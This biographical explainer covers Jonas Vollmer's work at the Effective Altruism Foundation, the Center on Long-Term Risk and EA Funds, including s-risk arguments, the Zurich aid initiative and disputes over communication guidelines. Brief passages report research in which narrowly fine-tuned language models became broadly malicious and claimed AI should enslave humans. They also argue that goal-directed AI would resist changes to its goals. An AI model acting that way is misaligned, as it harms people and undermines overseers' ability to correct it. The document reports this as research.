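# Jonas Vollmer on suffering risks, effective altruism funding and AI strategy

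## Who Jonas Vollmer is and which organisations he has run

Jonas Vollmer is a nonprofit manager and investor who has worked since the mid-2010s in effective altruism and on preparing for advanced artificial intelligence. He helped lead the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He then ran the grantmaking platform EA Funds and co-founded the Atlas Fellowship for exceptional students. He was later chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project when it published *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid progress to superintelligence. While in that job, he also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and invests in AI companies.

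Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, usually because far more people may live in the future than live now. Longtermists tend to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

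The organisations Vollmer led in the late 2010s worried more about suffering risks, or s-risks, than about extinction. S-risks are risks of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Extinction need not involve such suffering, since an empty planet contains none. A civilisation could also avoid extinction but spread across the galaxy and keep vast numbers of minds in misery. People who hold suffering-focused views, a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness, have an obvious reason to put s-risks first.

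### From EAF to the AI Futures Project

Vollmer posts as Jonas V on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, where he gives his background as medicine (a bachelor's degree) and economics (a master's). The AI Futures Project, in a 2025 funding proposal, credits him with 11 years of founding and leading AI safety nonprofits, which puts the start around 2014. "AI safety" only loosely describes the early part of that period. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) describes itself as a Berlin-based charity with 11 to 16 full-time-equivalent staff, and most of its work had little to do with AI. It supported 32 local EA groups in the German-speaking countries, raised money, including about €3 million from the poker world since 2014, and processed tax-deductible donations from five countries to more than thirty EA organisations. Its research and advocacy on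 s-risks, some of it about AI, was done by an arm called the Foundational Research Institute, which received a third of EAF's budget of roughly 954,000 Swiss francs.

EAF issued those plans in its own name. The plans for 2019 and 2020 were posted from Vollmer's forum account, and on 6 March 2020 he announced there that EAF and FRI were now the Center on Long-Term Risk, so that the s-risk work of both had a single name. His importance in these years is clearer than his exact title. He "ran" CLR according to his forum biography and co-founded it according to the AI Futures Project, but neither source gives his job title or dates.

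His time at EA Funds has firmer dates. EA Funds is a platform through which donors give to expert-managed funds. In his first announcement for it, on 20 August 2020, he wrote that the EA Meta Fund had become the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which pays for building the EA community. In December 2020 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes longtermist grants, many of them on AI safety, introduced him as the person "heading EA Funds" and as an occasional adviser to them. EA Funds separated from its parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the same month. By March 2021 he was also acting interim chairperson of the EAIF until a permanent one could take over, according to *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Vollmer and Deere). The last EA Funds announcement from his own account is from June 2021.

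Vollmer's next project was the Atlas Fellowship, a programme he says he "helped set up" and describes as researching talent search and scholarships. An undated EA Funds team page that gives Atlas as his affiliation also lists him as an adviser to both the LTFF and the EAIF, so he kept some involvement in grantmaking.

Macroscopic Ventures began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. It later took its current name. The available descriptions of Vollmer's role are vague. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, he "helps manage" the organisation. The entry *Jonas Vollmer* in an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an April 2025 post that describes him as "a VC" (venture capitalist) there.

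Vollmer was COO of the AI Futures Project, where he worked on communications and operations. According to the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of its scenario *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Vollmer gave feedback throughout and helped build the website. He also helped run the tabletop exercises that informed the text, which were role-playing simulations of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forecasts are credited to his close colleagues, which matters for anyone who wants to quote the scenario as his opinion.

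Vollmer was still listed as COO on the AI Futures Project's team page in a copy from February 2026, but the December 2026 version omits him. Lauren Mangla, the managing director, now handles communications and manages the operations team. Neither version gives a date or a reason for the change. In about July 2026, Vollmer posted the final report on the project's grant on Manifund, a charity funding site. This hints that he still had some tie to the project then, although a person who opened a grant may well close it after leaving. The February page also listed him as helping to manage Macroscopic Ventures, so that may be his main work today.

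### What he has written

Vollmer has published a great deal, but very little of it is essays. Of the twenty most recent entries on his forum list, which run from December 2018 to November 2023, eleven concern EA Funds and four concern EAF. Three list a colleague's account first. The longest of the twenty is a report on the EAIF's May 2021 grants, with a reading time of 42 minutes, and the second longest is EAF's plan for 2020. "Some quick notes on 'effective altruism'", the title that most suggests a statement of his general outlook, takes three minutes to read.

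Vollmer does much of his arguing in replies to other people. His forum profile lists 586 comments, in which he typically states a view and gives his reasons in a few lines. He thinks, for instance, that nine-member boards are often a bad idea because many of the members engage only shallowly and nobody feels responsible, and that three to six members is best for most EA organisations. He notes on his profile that the opinions there are his own and not his employer's unless he says otherwise. But EAF's published plans show what its leaders could agree to put out, and Vollmer's private view may have differed from them at any given point.

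### The Zurich ballot initiative

The long post *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid*, from January 2020, is an exception. In it, Vollmer recounts in the first person a campaign that had taken more than three years, gives its cost and lists the mistakes.

In 2016 EAF, then still based in Basel, tried to force a binding vote in Zurich, where residents can do so by gathering 3,000 handwritten signatures within six months. It chose Zurich for its large budget and left-to-centre majority, and most of the volunteers who collected signatures were animal rights activists EAF already knew. The proposal asked the city to give one percent of its budget to highly effective aid organisations. Independent research would guide the choice, particularly randomised controlled trials, which compare people randomly assigned to receive an intervention with people who don't receive it. The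 proposal would have raised aid spending from about $3 million to $87 million a year.

Vollmer considers both the size of the increase and the fixation on trials mistakes, and he attributes them to internal disagreements that EAF never took the time to resolve. The city council and influential charities reacted badly. Because voters tend to follow the council's official recommendation, he estimated the chance of winning at under one percent, and EAF planned to withdraw the proposal before it could be voted down.

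Swiss authorities commonly answer an initiative with a counterproposal, and Zurich was drafting one, though the first draft did not mention effectiveness. On 28 June 2018 Vollmer presented the case to the council's financial commission and persuaded its members to make significant changes in return for a promise to withdraw the original initiative. The council backed the new text by 79 votes to 38. It set aid at between $5 million and $17 million a year, with an exception for periods of budget deficit, and required the city to base grants on "the available scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness". Vollmer estimated a 77 percent chance that this version would pass, close to the 75 percent pass rate of earlier counterproposals in the city. On 17 November 2019 it won 69.7 percent of the vote on a turnout of 36 percent. He expected the budget to settle at around $8 million,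 so the word "doubled" in his title, if anything, understates the increase.

The campaign cost about $220,000, most of which was senior staff time that Vollmer valued at $190,000. Cash spending was low, at $9,000 for signatures, $9,000 for other salaries and $5,000 for the vote campaign. To estimate the benefit, he took an increase of $5 million a year, lowered it to an expected $4 million to allow for deficit years, and discounted about 50 years of payments at rates between 2 and 12 percent. That gave a present value of $20–160 million. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, since a steady $4 million a year for 50 years is worth about $126 million at 2 percent and $33 million at 12 percent.

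The campaign had therefore raised between $80 and $1,100 for Zurich's aid budget per dollar spent. Vollmer assumed that direct cash transfers to poor people do between one and ten times as much good as the new budget would, so each dollar spent on the campaign was worth $20–600 in cash transfers. It was worth between $1.40 and $50 in donations to the top charities of GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness.

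This last range is equivalent to a donation of between $0.3 million and $11 million. That is consistent with the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) plans for 2018, which predicted a result worth "several million" to GiveWell charities. At the lower end, EAF would have done nearly as well by giving the $220,000 to a GiveWell charity instead. Vollmer added that the result looks less attractive to a longtermist, since the money can only go to development.

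All these figures come from a campaign that won. One commenter recalled that Vollmer, in his post introducing the initiative, had put the base rate of success for ballot initiatives at 11 percent, and calculated that accounting for likely failures reduces a return of 100 to 1 to about 10 to 1. That correction is probably too harsh, because a counterproposal is much more likely to pass than an initiative. Still, the commenter was right to count failures, as shown by the other initiatives EAF launched through its animal-advocacy project, Sentience Politics. Voters rejected a federal ban on factory farming, basic rights for primates in the canton of Basel-City and a "sustainable nutrition" proposal in Basel. Counterproposals on nutrition passed in Zurich and Lucerne, but only after the words "plant-based" and "animal-friendly" had been removed, and a Berlin district adopted a weakened version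 without a vote. Including the aid vote, four of seven attempts partly succeeded, and none passed as EAF first wrote it. The initiatives seem to have worked best as a way to get cities to negotiate.

Vollmer drew a similar lesson when the same commenter recommended opinion polls. He replied that politicians have firmer and better-informed views than the public and shape the recommendation that voters follow. Talking to them also takes only a few hours, while a poll costs thousands of dollars. He said the project had nearly failed for lack of early talks with politicians. He agreed that polling would be crucial for a federal vote.

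Another reader noticed that the estimate left out the cost to Zurich, which would have to raise taxes or cut other spending. Vollmer doubted that including it would change the numbers by more than 10 percent, which is a reasonable guess if one only compares how much good the same sum does in a very rich city and in a very poor country. But the reader's deeper objection was about consent. On some moral views, such as the philosopher Michael Huemer's, taxation resembles theft, however well the city spends the money. Vollmer granted that a non-consequentialist analysis, which judges acts by more than their results, might reach a different conclusion. He also pointed to an opposing argument, which he associated with the philosopher Thomas Pogge, that rich countries owe poor ones something because they have harmed them through colonialism, tax havens and farm subsidies. He was unsure whether such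 considerations weaken or strengthen the case for aid.

The most damaging objection to the estimate concerned the effectiveness clause. A commenter asked whether anyone could stop officials who wanted to open an art gallery in a poor country. Vollmer did not think citizens could sue, at least not ordinarily. He relied instead on a grants committee that included some academics, on friendly council members who could submit motions, and on someone with knowledge of development who might spend a few hours a year nudging the administration. EAF later hired a person to do that for a couple of hours a month. Vollmer also argued that money sent from a city with a GDP of $180,000 per person to countries about a hundred times poorer probably does good even when officials spend it inefficiently.

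Perhaps it does, but then the benefit comes from the size of the budget, and the clause that made this an EA project adds little. Whether the campaign returned about $1.40 or about $50 on the dollar depends heavily on how well Zurich spends the money, and Vollmer had only an assumption about that. In 2025 a reader asked under the post what the city was doing with its budget, but nobody replied.

EAF had moved on to other work long before the victory. Its plans for 2018 already listed development aid among the first activities it would drop if money ran short. When Vollmer wrote about the victory, he explained that the organisation now had "a different focus" and had little time to make sure the new law was carried out.

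## Why he worked on suffering risks, and how he wanted them discussed

EAF's new focus was s-risks from advanced AI. It explained the change in two yearly plans, one for 2019 (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2018) and *Our plans for 2020* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2019), whose website copy carries the organisation's later name. Vollmer posted both plans. They use "we", but the acknowledgements in the second use "I" and thank six people other than him, so he probably drafted it. Neither plan argues for s-risk work at any length, and the fuller arguments are in essays by his colleagues.

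### The argument

The argument starts from the vast future population that longtermists care about. Part of it might consist of digital minds, which can suffer according to some theories of consciousness but not others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* states the case most fully. It can't be used to establish Vollmer's exact wording, because it cites work from 2023 and he left in June 2020, according to the center's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. But EAF's plans already relied on the same basic steps.

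A bigger and richer civilisation can contain more suffering as well as more happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which sped up economic growth and led to factory farming. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. In CLR's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor similarly complained that people discuss the future as if the only options were extinction and utopia. This leaves out futures with vast suffering, which might be a side effect of something else, such as huge computations that involve suffering minds. Someone might also cause it on purpose, or it might occur without anyone causing it or trying to stop it, as with most wild animals today.

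Preventing even a terrible outcome is a poor cause to work on if nobody can tell which actions make it less likely. Critics of longtermism call this problem cluelessness. CLR answers that the world may soon enter a state that lasts for a very long time, and that people today only need to foresee which state that will be. Advanced AI could bring this about. Software is easy to copy, and an AI with goals has a reason to protect them, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. The first AI able to beat its rivals and keep its goals could therefore determine much of the long-term future.

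The argument is most vulnerable here because somebody still has to know which kinds of AI lead towards s-risks. That forecast is very hard, though not hopeless like the one it replaces. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) admits this difficulty. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it was still studying how its own interventions might backfire.

The remaining premise is neglect. Hardly anyone was trying to prevent s-risks, so the best opportunities were probably still open.

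### What EAF gave up and took up

In the plan for 2019, EAF proposed to hand most of its community building in the German-speaking countries to the Centre for Effective Altruism, local groups and another support organisation. It would keep raising several million dollars a year for other charities but stop trying to expand that work. Only about 15 percent of the money raised was going to long-term causes.

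Research on how AI systems bargain and make decisions took their place, along with workshops and grants for outside researchers. One idea was the surrogate goal, an extra and fairly unimportant goal that designers give an AI so that an extortionist threatens that goal instead of what people really care about. When a reader asked what set EAF's research apart from that of other longtermist groups, the answer was its philosophical focus, which in practice meant a focus on conflict involving AI systems.

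The plan for 2020 explains why conflict came first. In his research agenda for EAF, Jesse Clifton writes that s-risks might come from malevolence, accidents or conflict, and that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. If one side cares a lot about preventing suffering, the other can gain by threatening to cause it.

EAF ran three workshops in 2019. The one in the San Francisco Bay Area drew 21 researchers, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. The new fund made six grants worth $221,306. EAF admitted that it had published less research than it intended. Its budget rose from $925,000 for 12 full-time-equivalent staff in 2019 to $994,000 for 7.4 in 2020, partly because London is expensive.

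### How much depends on ethics

An example with made-up numbers, which are not Vollmer's, shows how much all this depends on a suffering-focused view. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 98 percent chance of a future with 100 units of happiness and a 2 percent chance of a future with 100 units of suffering. Extinction counts as zero. One project cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Another, for the same money, cuts the chance of the future with suffering by a tenth of a percentage point, replacing it with a neutral one. Let w be the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. The extinction project is then worth 0.01 × (98 − 2w), and the s-risk project is worth 0.001 × 100w.

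| Weight on suffering (w) | Value of the extinction project | Value of the s-risk project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 100 | −1.02 | 10 |

The ranking reverses at a weight of about 8. Above 49 the extinction project does harm, because survival then brings more weighted suffering than happiness. Some philosophers accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. On that view the 98 doesn't count in the extinction project's favor, so the project does harm at any weight, at least if one ignores the people alive today, as the example does.

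But the ranking can also flip without any special view about suffering. Keep w at 1, and suppose that so many people already work on extinction that the same money reduces that risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. The extinction project is then worth 0.096 and the s-risk project still 0.1. Or suppose instead that the miserable future has a 20 percent chance and the s-risk project removes the same share of it as before. The extinction project is then worth 0.6 and the s-risk project 1.

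EAF told donors who did not hold suffering-focused views that the field's neglect was a stronger reason to support EAF than pessimism about the future. That was sensible, since the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, according to CLR's guide. For someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, the case for funding this work therefore depends almost entirely on what an extra dollar achieves. The early evidence on this was weak. EAF ended 2019 with another $600,000 in its fund that it had not managed to give away, partly because it had failed to fill a grantmaking post. A neglected field may offer cheap opportunities but also have few people worth funding.

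CLR also argues that preventing suffering looks like a safe choice for people who are unsure about ethics, because most moral views count severe suffering as bad but differ on what is good. The usual reply is that uncertain people should first keep humanity alive, so that it has time to work out what matters. CLR answers that s-risks also tend to occur in futures no longer controlled by human values. This is a fair point, but it only shows that extinction and s-risks would both cut moral reflection short, which is no reason to put s-risks first.

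### The communication guidelines

The bottom row of the table worried Vollmer and his colleagues, because someone who gives suffering enough weight may decide that extinction would be good and try to help cause it. In March 2019 Vollmer, Gloor, Althaus and Stefan Torges, by then Vollmer's co-executive director at EAF, wrote guidelines on how to discuss these subjects.

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) consider three beliefs dangerous in combination: that the future will probably contain more bad than good; that people should maximise expected value by their own lights, even against common sense and the values of most others; and that people should take their explicit beliefs literally and act on them. EAF already discouraged the second, and it didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which is a core part of effective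 altruism. They therefore proposed to promote pessimism about the future less.

They asked writers to consider whether a reader could conclude that causing extinction might be a good idea. They thought it was usually better to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how bad the future could be overall. Researchers could still share riskier material privately.

The authors said that writers who insisted on discussing the fundamental questions should "go beyond academic norms" and include some of the best arguments against their own position. They listed texts that writers could cite on the value of future lives and on moral uncertainty. They also said that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, so the best case for s-risk work rests on strong moral assumptions or on how neglected the work is. Vollmer put his name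 to this, and it fits what EAF told its donors. His organisation's work on s-risks was not based on thinking that the future was probably terrible.

The authors also wanted writers to promote compromise and to acknowledge that reducing extinction risk is another way to improve the future. They advised using graphic descriptions of suffering only where essential, and with context, because they can lead to rash decisions and make unlikely outcomes seem likely. This advice applied to all public communication, from social media to scholarly publications.

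The authors were motivated partly by a fear of violence. They knew of no actual case, but they expected any attempt to cause extinction to fail or backfire, and probably to increase suffering. They declared severe violence in the name of doing good unacceptable and asked people to tell Vollmer about anyone who advocated it.

The other motive was cooperation. Most effective altruists want a flourishing future, and a pessimist who sabotaged it would harm what they value. The authors also said openly that they expected retreats with leading AI alignment researchers and better access to large donors and talented people in return.

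Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes now called Coefficient Giving, wrote the companion document for the other side, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. He asked writers to acknowledge that the future might go badly even if humanity survives, and to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. He also asked them to mention ways to reduce astronomical harms where this seemed helpful and the audience was receptive. He suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask someone like Vollmer or Gloor for comments. His endorsers included the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy itself and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

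Both documents tell writers to put the truth first when it conflicts with cooperation. Beckstead specifically told them not to cite work they don't think deserves it. EAF's honesty clause forbids less than it seems to. EAF did not ask anyone to lie, but its main recommendation was to leave something out. As a result, a reader who finds only practical articles can't tell whether the writer thinks the future will be bad.

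### Knutsson's criticism and EAF's replies

Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student at Stockholm University and former FRI researcher, objected to the arrangement. He asked FRI to remove him from its website in July 2019 and made his objections public in October. Knutsson (2019) suspected that a funder and its grantee had privately agreed on which moral views people should express publicly, and that a large grant had served partly to silence pessimists.

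Nobody seriously disputes that both documents were initially kept secret. Torges sent them to Knutsson on 18 July 2019, and they included instructions to ask before passing them on. Yet EAF promised "full transparency" on its website. EAF explained that it had sent its guidelines to the most active authors and had planned a general update at the end of the year. In the plan for 2020, it conceded that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner. It released the guidelines, apparently in December 2019, after waiting to hear whether Beckstead's supporters wanted to publish theirs. The July version is still missing from the record. Knutsson believed that EAF had softened the text after he complained, and EAF declined to send him the earlier version.

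The grant is harder to judge. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, dates the $1,000,000 award to July 2019, the month Beckstead finished his guidelines. Beckstead was also one of two people who investigated the grant, and EAF's guidelines suggested citing his dissertation. Knutsson gathered from an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. He also reports hearing that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them.

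Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work and that such work could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. EAF cited the grant as an example of the funder interest it expected the guidelines to produce. Both sides therefore acknowledged a connection, but it remains unclear whether the money was conditional on the guidelines. When Knutsson asked, Open Philanthropy referred him to its grant page. Knutsson (2019) reports that, in his exchange with EAF, Torges said he could not share more and later that EAF did not want to engage. These responses don't prove that there was an explicit deal, though Open Philanthropy had been so open about what it wanted that it hardly needed to impose a condition.

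Knutsson's evidence of suppression is a few private contacts. After a journal had accepted "The World Destruction Argument", Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Torges also approached a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar on pessimism about the future. Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken to someone about to post on the EA Forum, and that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

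These accounts come from Knutsson alone. He says he does not know what Torges told the professor, and he ascribes no malice to anyone at EAF. Torges dropped his suggestion about the title when Knutsson refused, and the forum post appeared with a quotation from his paper, so the effects he documents were small. Still, academics have good reason to be wary when the recipient of a large grant suggests changes to a paper that challenges the moral views of the person who investigated the grant. EAF's honesty clause does not address this concern, because it covers what writers say but not who pressures them.

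Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the only motive. Classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, seems to imply that killing everyone would be right if happier beings took their place. If the worry was dangerous conclusions, it is unclear why only pessimists were asked to keep quiet. The documents partly address this objection. Beckstead included the same ban on violence and told his readers to cite work on moral uncertainty and against naive consequentialism, but he did not ask optimists to say less about how good the future could be. EAF itself had listed other motives, including ones related to donors.

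A commenter on the EA Forum similarly objected that the deal seemed unfair, because optimists only had to mention bad futures, which they should care about anyway, while suffering-focused writers had to undermine their own views. EAF replied that the requests in the two documents were fairly similar, that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter accepted that the deal might be fair overall but still saw a difference.

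The texts support the commenter's claim. Beckstead asked his readers to flag their assumptions, which any careful author should do, and attached several conditions to the request that mattered most to EAF. Vollmer and his co-authors asked their readers to argue against themselves and to drop a subject where possible. EAF may still have made a good trade. Torges told Knutsson that it had already been able to comment on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book. But this mainly helped people who wanted more work on s-risks, and did much less for anyone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics itself.

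### What became of the programme

CLR planned to assess the guidelines at the end of 2020 but postponed this by a few months. By then Vollmer had left, and CLR had added malevolence as a second focus alongside conflict. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

Most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) work in 2026 falls under two research agendas, according to its *Research* overview. One concerns malicious traits in language models, such as spitefulness and sadism. CLR researchers helped discover that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it malicious in general, so that it even asserts that AI should enslave humans. They have since worked on ways to stop such traits from spreading during training.

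The other agenda, on safe Pareto improvements, continues the work on conflict that EAF took up under Vollmer. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. The surrogate goal is an early version of the idea. CLR wants AI companies to adopt policies that make such bargaining more likely. Its funders include Macroscopic Ventures, the grantmaker Vollmer later helped manage.

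## Grantmaking at EA Funds and the Atlas Fellowship

EAF had struggled to give its money away. At EA Funds, which Vollmer took over in 2020, the problem was too many applications for reviewers who were volunteers with other jobs. The November 2020 grant round drew a record number of applications, and the March 2021 round broke that record.

### How EA Funds works

A donor to EA Funds picks one of four funds and leaves the choice of projects to that fund's managers. The managers read applications, ask for references and vote. EA Funds then pays the grants, some to individuals who have a plan but no organisation. Committees run the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Animal Welfare Fund. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, and his staff manage the Global Health and Development Fund.

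As executive director, Vollmer helped choose the managers and set the rules they worked under. The LTFF's managers decided its grants. He was closer to the EAIF's decisions because he chaired that fund until Max Daniel took over in July 2021. On 3 June 2021 he posted the report on the EAIF's May grants and an invitation to ask the managers anything. Jonas V's forum list shows 216 comments on the two posts.

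Vollmer favoured riskier grants than EA Funds was making in global health. In the comments on his and Deere's March 2021 announcement, he said he would like a fund for "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures in pursuit of a few large successes. His model was a campaign that had helped move £2.5 billion of British aid money towards research on neglected tropical diseases. He also mentioned tobacco taxes and ballot initiatives, presumably thinking of Zurich for the latter. A GiveWell employee replied that Hassenfeld's fund could already support policy work and other risky projects, and Vollmer doubted that a new fund was necessary.

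EA Funds split only partly from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in December 2020. It ran its own affairs but remained legally part of CEA, and three CEA trustees sat with Vollmer on the committee that appointed the new managers. Vollmer and Deere hoped that fixed terms and clearer expectations would make managers more comfortable disagreeing with people at either organisation.

### Who chooses the grantmakers

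EA Funds looked for new managers between December 2020 and February 2021 without advertising the posts. It asked existing managers, trustees and advisers to suggest candidates, who could then suggest others. The 66 new applicants had to evaluate a grant and propose projects that a fund might help create. At least two reviewers graded most of the work without knowing whose it was. Successful candidates got two-year terms, starting with a trial round.

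Vollmer and Deere gave three reasons for keeping the search private. Managers control a lot of money and see sensitive data, so EA Funds wanted people whose record it could check. They also argued that well-connected managers do better work and that public hiring takes more of everyone's time. As evidence, they reported that people recommended directly to EA Funds had done better on the anonymous tests than people recommended by other candidates or community members.

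That is some evidence that their advisers could spot talent, but it can't show what a public call would have found, because nobody outside these networks took the test. They worried that relying on informal references could create an echo chamber, and decided to give references and test results moderate weight each. The circle was small. Daniel, whom they appointed to the EAIF, had led EAF's research arm and still sat on CLR's board. Nick Beckstead, one of the trustees who chose him, had written the companion to EAF's communication guidelines. Committee members recused themselves from some decisions, so these ties are not evidence of favouritism.

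One commenter objected that everyone at the EAIF seemed to be a longtermist, although the fund supports community building for the whole movement. Vollmer agreed that the fund needed other views. He said that far more of the strong applications had come from longtermists, and he pointed to Ben Kuhn, a guest manager who worked on nearer-term problems. But the imbalance among applicants may have come from asking mostly longtermists for names.

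Brian Tan, a forum user interested in becoming a guest manager, asked for a public application form. Vollmer replied that if 200 people each spent an hour on a form, the community would lose 200 hours to choose about five guest managers, who would together work only about 250 hours. Tan then proposed a ten-minute form, followed by an hour-long one for the best 10 to 30 candidates, which would reduce the total to between 43 and 63 hours. Vollmer granted that this could be a good idea once EA Funds could screen applications faster. He added that the existing process would have found anyone as well connected as Tan. This was probably true, but Tan was also worried about good candidates whom nobody would think to recommend.

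When Peter Hurford asked why the guest managers were anonymous, Vollmer named all four within an hour and a half and said he had only wanted to avoid updating a list. The conflict-of-interest policy took much longer. A commenter asked for it on 30 March 2021, and Vollmer hoped to publish it within weeks. After a reminder in January 2022, he posted a draft and explained that EA Funds was short of staff.

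Under the draft, managers had to disclose close friendships, romantic relationships, shared housing and close working relationships to the fund's chair, and by default could not discuss or vote on the grant. It allowed exceptions. In one example, an AI safety researcher applying for a grant lives with the only manager who understands the research area. If no other good evaluator has time, the fund might make the grant anyway after careful discussion. Managers did not have to mention such conflicts in public reports.

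### Open applications and private grants

On 17 June 2021 Vollmer announced that people could apply to the LTFF and the EAIF at any time. The LTFF had been running three rounds a year, and its chair, Asya Bergal, was the main advocate of the change there, so Vollmer shouldn't get sole credit for it. The aim was to reach good projects that other funders were missing, some of which could not wait for a deadline.

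The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth $9.1 million. The share of applications it funded rose from 16 to 30 percent. Rolling applications can't explain all of this growth, since much more money was available by then. Rolling applications also made the work harder for part-time managers, who could no longer set aside a few busy weeks per round. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, but some waited far longer. Usually only one manager and the chair looked at an application.

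In November 2021, Bergal also announced that grantees could opt out of public reports, because the LTFF wanted to fund good projects whose organisers would not apply if they had to appear in public. The fund stopped requiring its overworked managers to write detailed explanations of their grants. These changes were reasonable if the fund's purpose is to make good grants, but bad for donors who wanted to check its judgement or learn from it. Together with the draft policy on conflicts of interest, the opt-out meant that a fund could support a manager's friend without outsiders learning of either the grant or the friendship.

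### The funds after Vollmer

Bergal had accepted a job at Open Philanthropy around the time she became the LTFF's chair. Vollmer and Deere wrote that they had considered this and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides. Daniel also joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both chairs worked for a funder that supplied much of their funds' money and paid for all of EA Funds' operations.

In 2023 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy decided to separate. The two chairs were to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with an offer to add two dollars to every dollar donated, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. The LTFF thought it could spend $1 million a month well but expected only about $360,000 a month, even with the matching money. By late December the LTFF had used up its match, while the EAIF had claimed only $1.3 million.

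The LTFF's managers decided in 2026 to close it. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017, and the managers had better uses for their time. Another reason was friction with CEA, which by then housed the funds' grantmaking again, despite their independence in 2020. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics created legal work and risks for CEA, and the author had begun to avoid some such grants.

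About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by LTFF manager Oliver Habryka. Another $0.9 million was to seed a new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds, led by Lowe Lundin. The new fund has its own name because the author thinks the LTFF's record mostly reflects particular people's judgement and a new team should earn its own record. It has kept the open application process from 2021, so anyone can still apply at any time without an introduction. A commenter expected many grants to go to the managers' friends and former colleagues, and thought this was acceptable in such a small field as long as people acknowledged it.

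### The name "effective altruism"

Vollmer would have liked to rename EA Funds. In *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"* (2021), posted the day after the new managers' appointment, he argued that the movement's name sounds arrogant, because calling oneself an altruist amounts to claiming moral superiority and calling oneself effective suggests that others are not. During the ballot initiative, Zurich officials had asked him, unprompted, why he thought they were ineffective.

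He also thought the name made agreeing with some ideas feel like taking on an identity. At a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders, around half of participants said they didn't identify as effective altruists. If the name put off academics and policymakers, it could limit the movement's growth. He suggested "global priorities community" as a replacement, but admitted he had spent about three minutes on alternatives. He wanted at least ten good ones before anyone compared them.

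Ryan Carey strongly supported the name "global priorities", which he found less self-congratulatory and better suited to large-scale change. Habryka said he had considered and rejected the same name in 2015, and he expected it to attract people who want power and status. Vollmer agreed that this was a danger. Others doubted that the new name would sound humbler. David Moss, for instance, had found that people dislike being told that their cause is not a priority at least as much as they dislike "effective altruism".

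Max Dalton of CEA gave the best evidence in the thread, a small survey of American college students. Those who had never heard of effective altruism mostly liked the sound of it and, as he recalled, rated it above 4 out of 5 on average. This counts against the idea that the name repels newcomers in general, but it doesn't address Vollmer's worry that professionals may hear it as a judgement on their own work. The survey also didn't test any other names.

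Vollmer later said that he had wanted a change of emphasis more than a change of name, according to *Why I prefer "Effective Altruism" to "Global Priorities"*, a post written in response to the discussion. He had earlier written, however, that he would "feel excited about rebranding" the movement. He had also said at the outset that the discussion was probably not very useful. Five years later, the movement and EA Funds still have the same names.

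### The Atlas Fellowship

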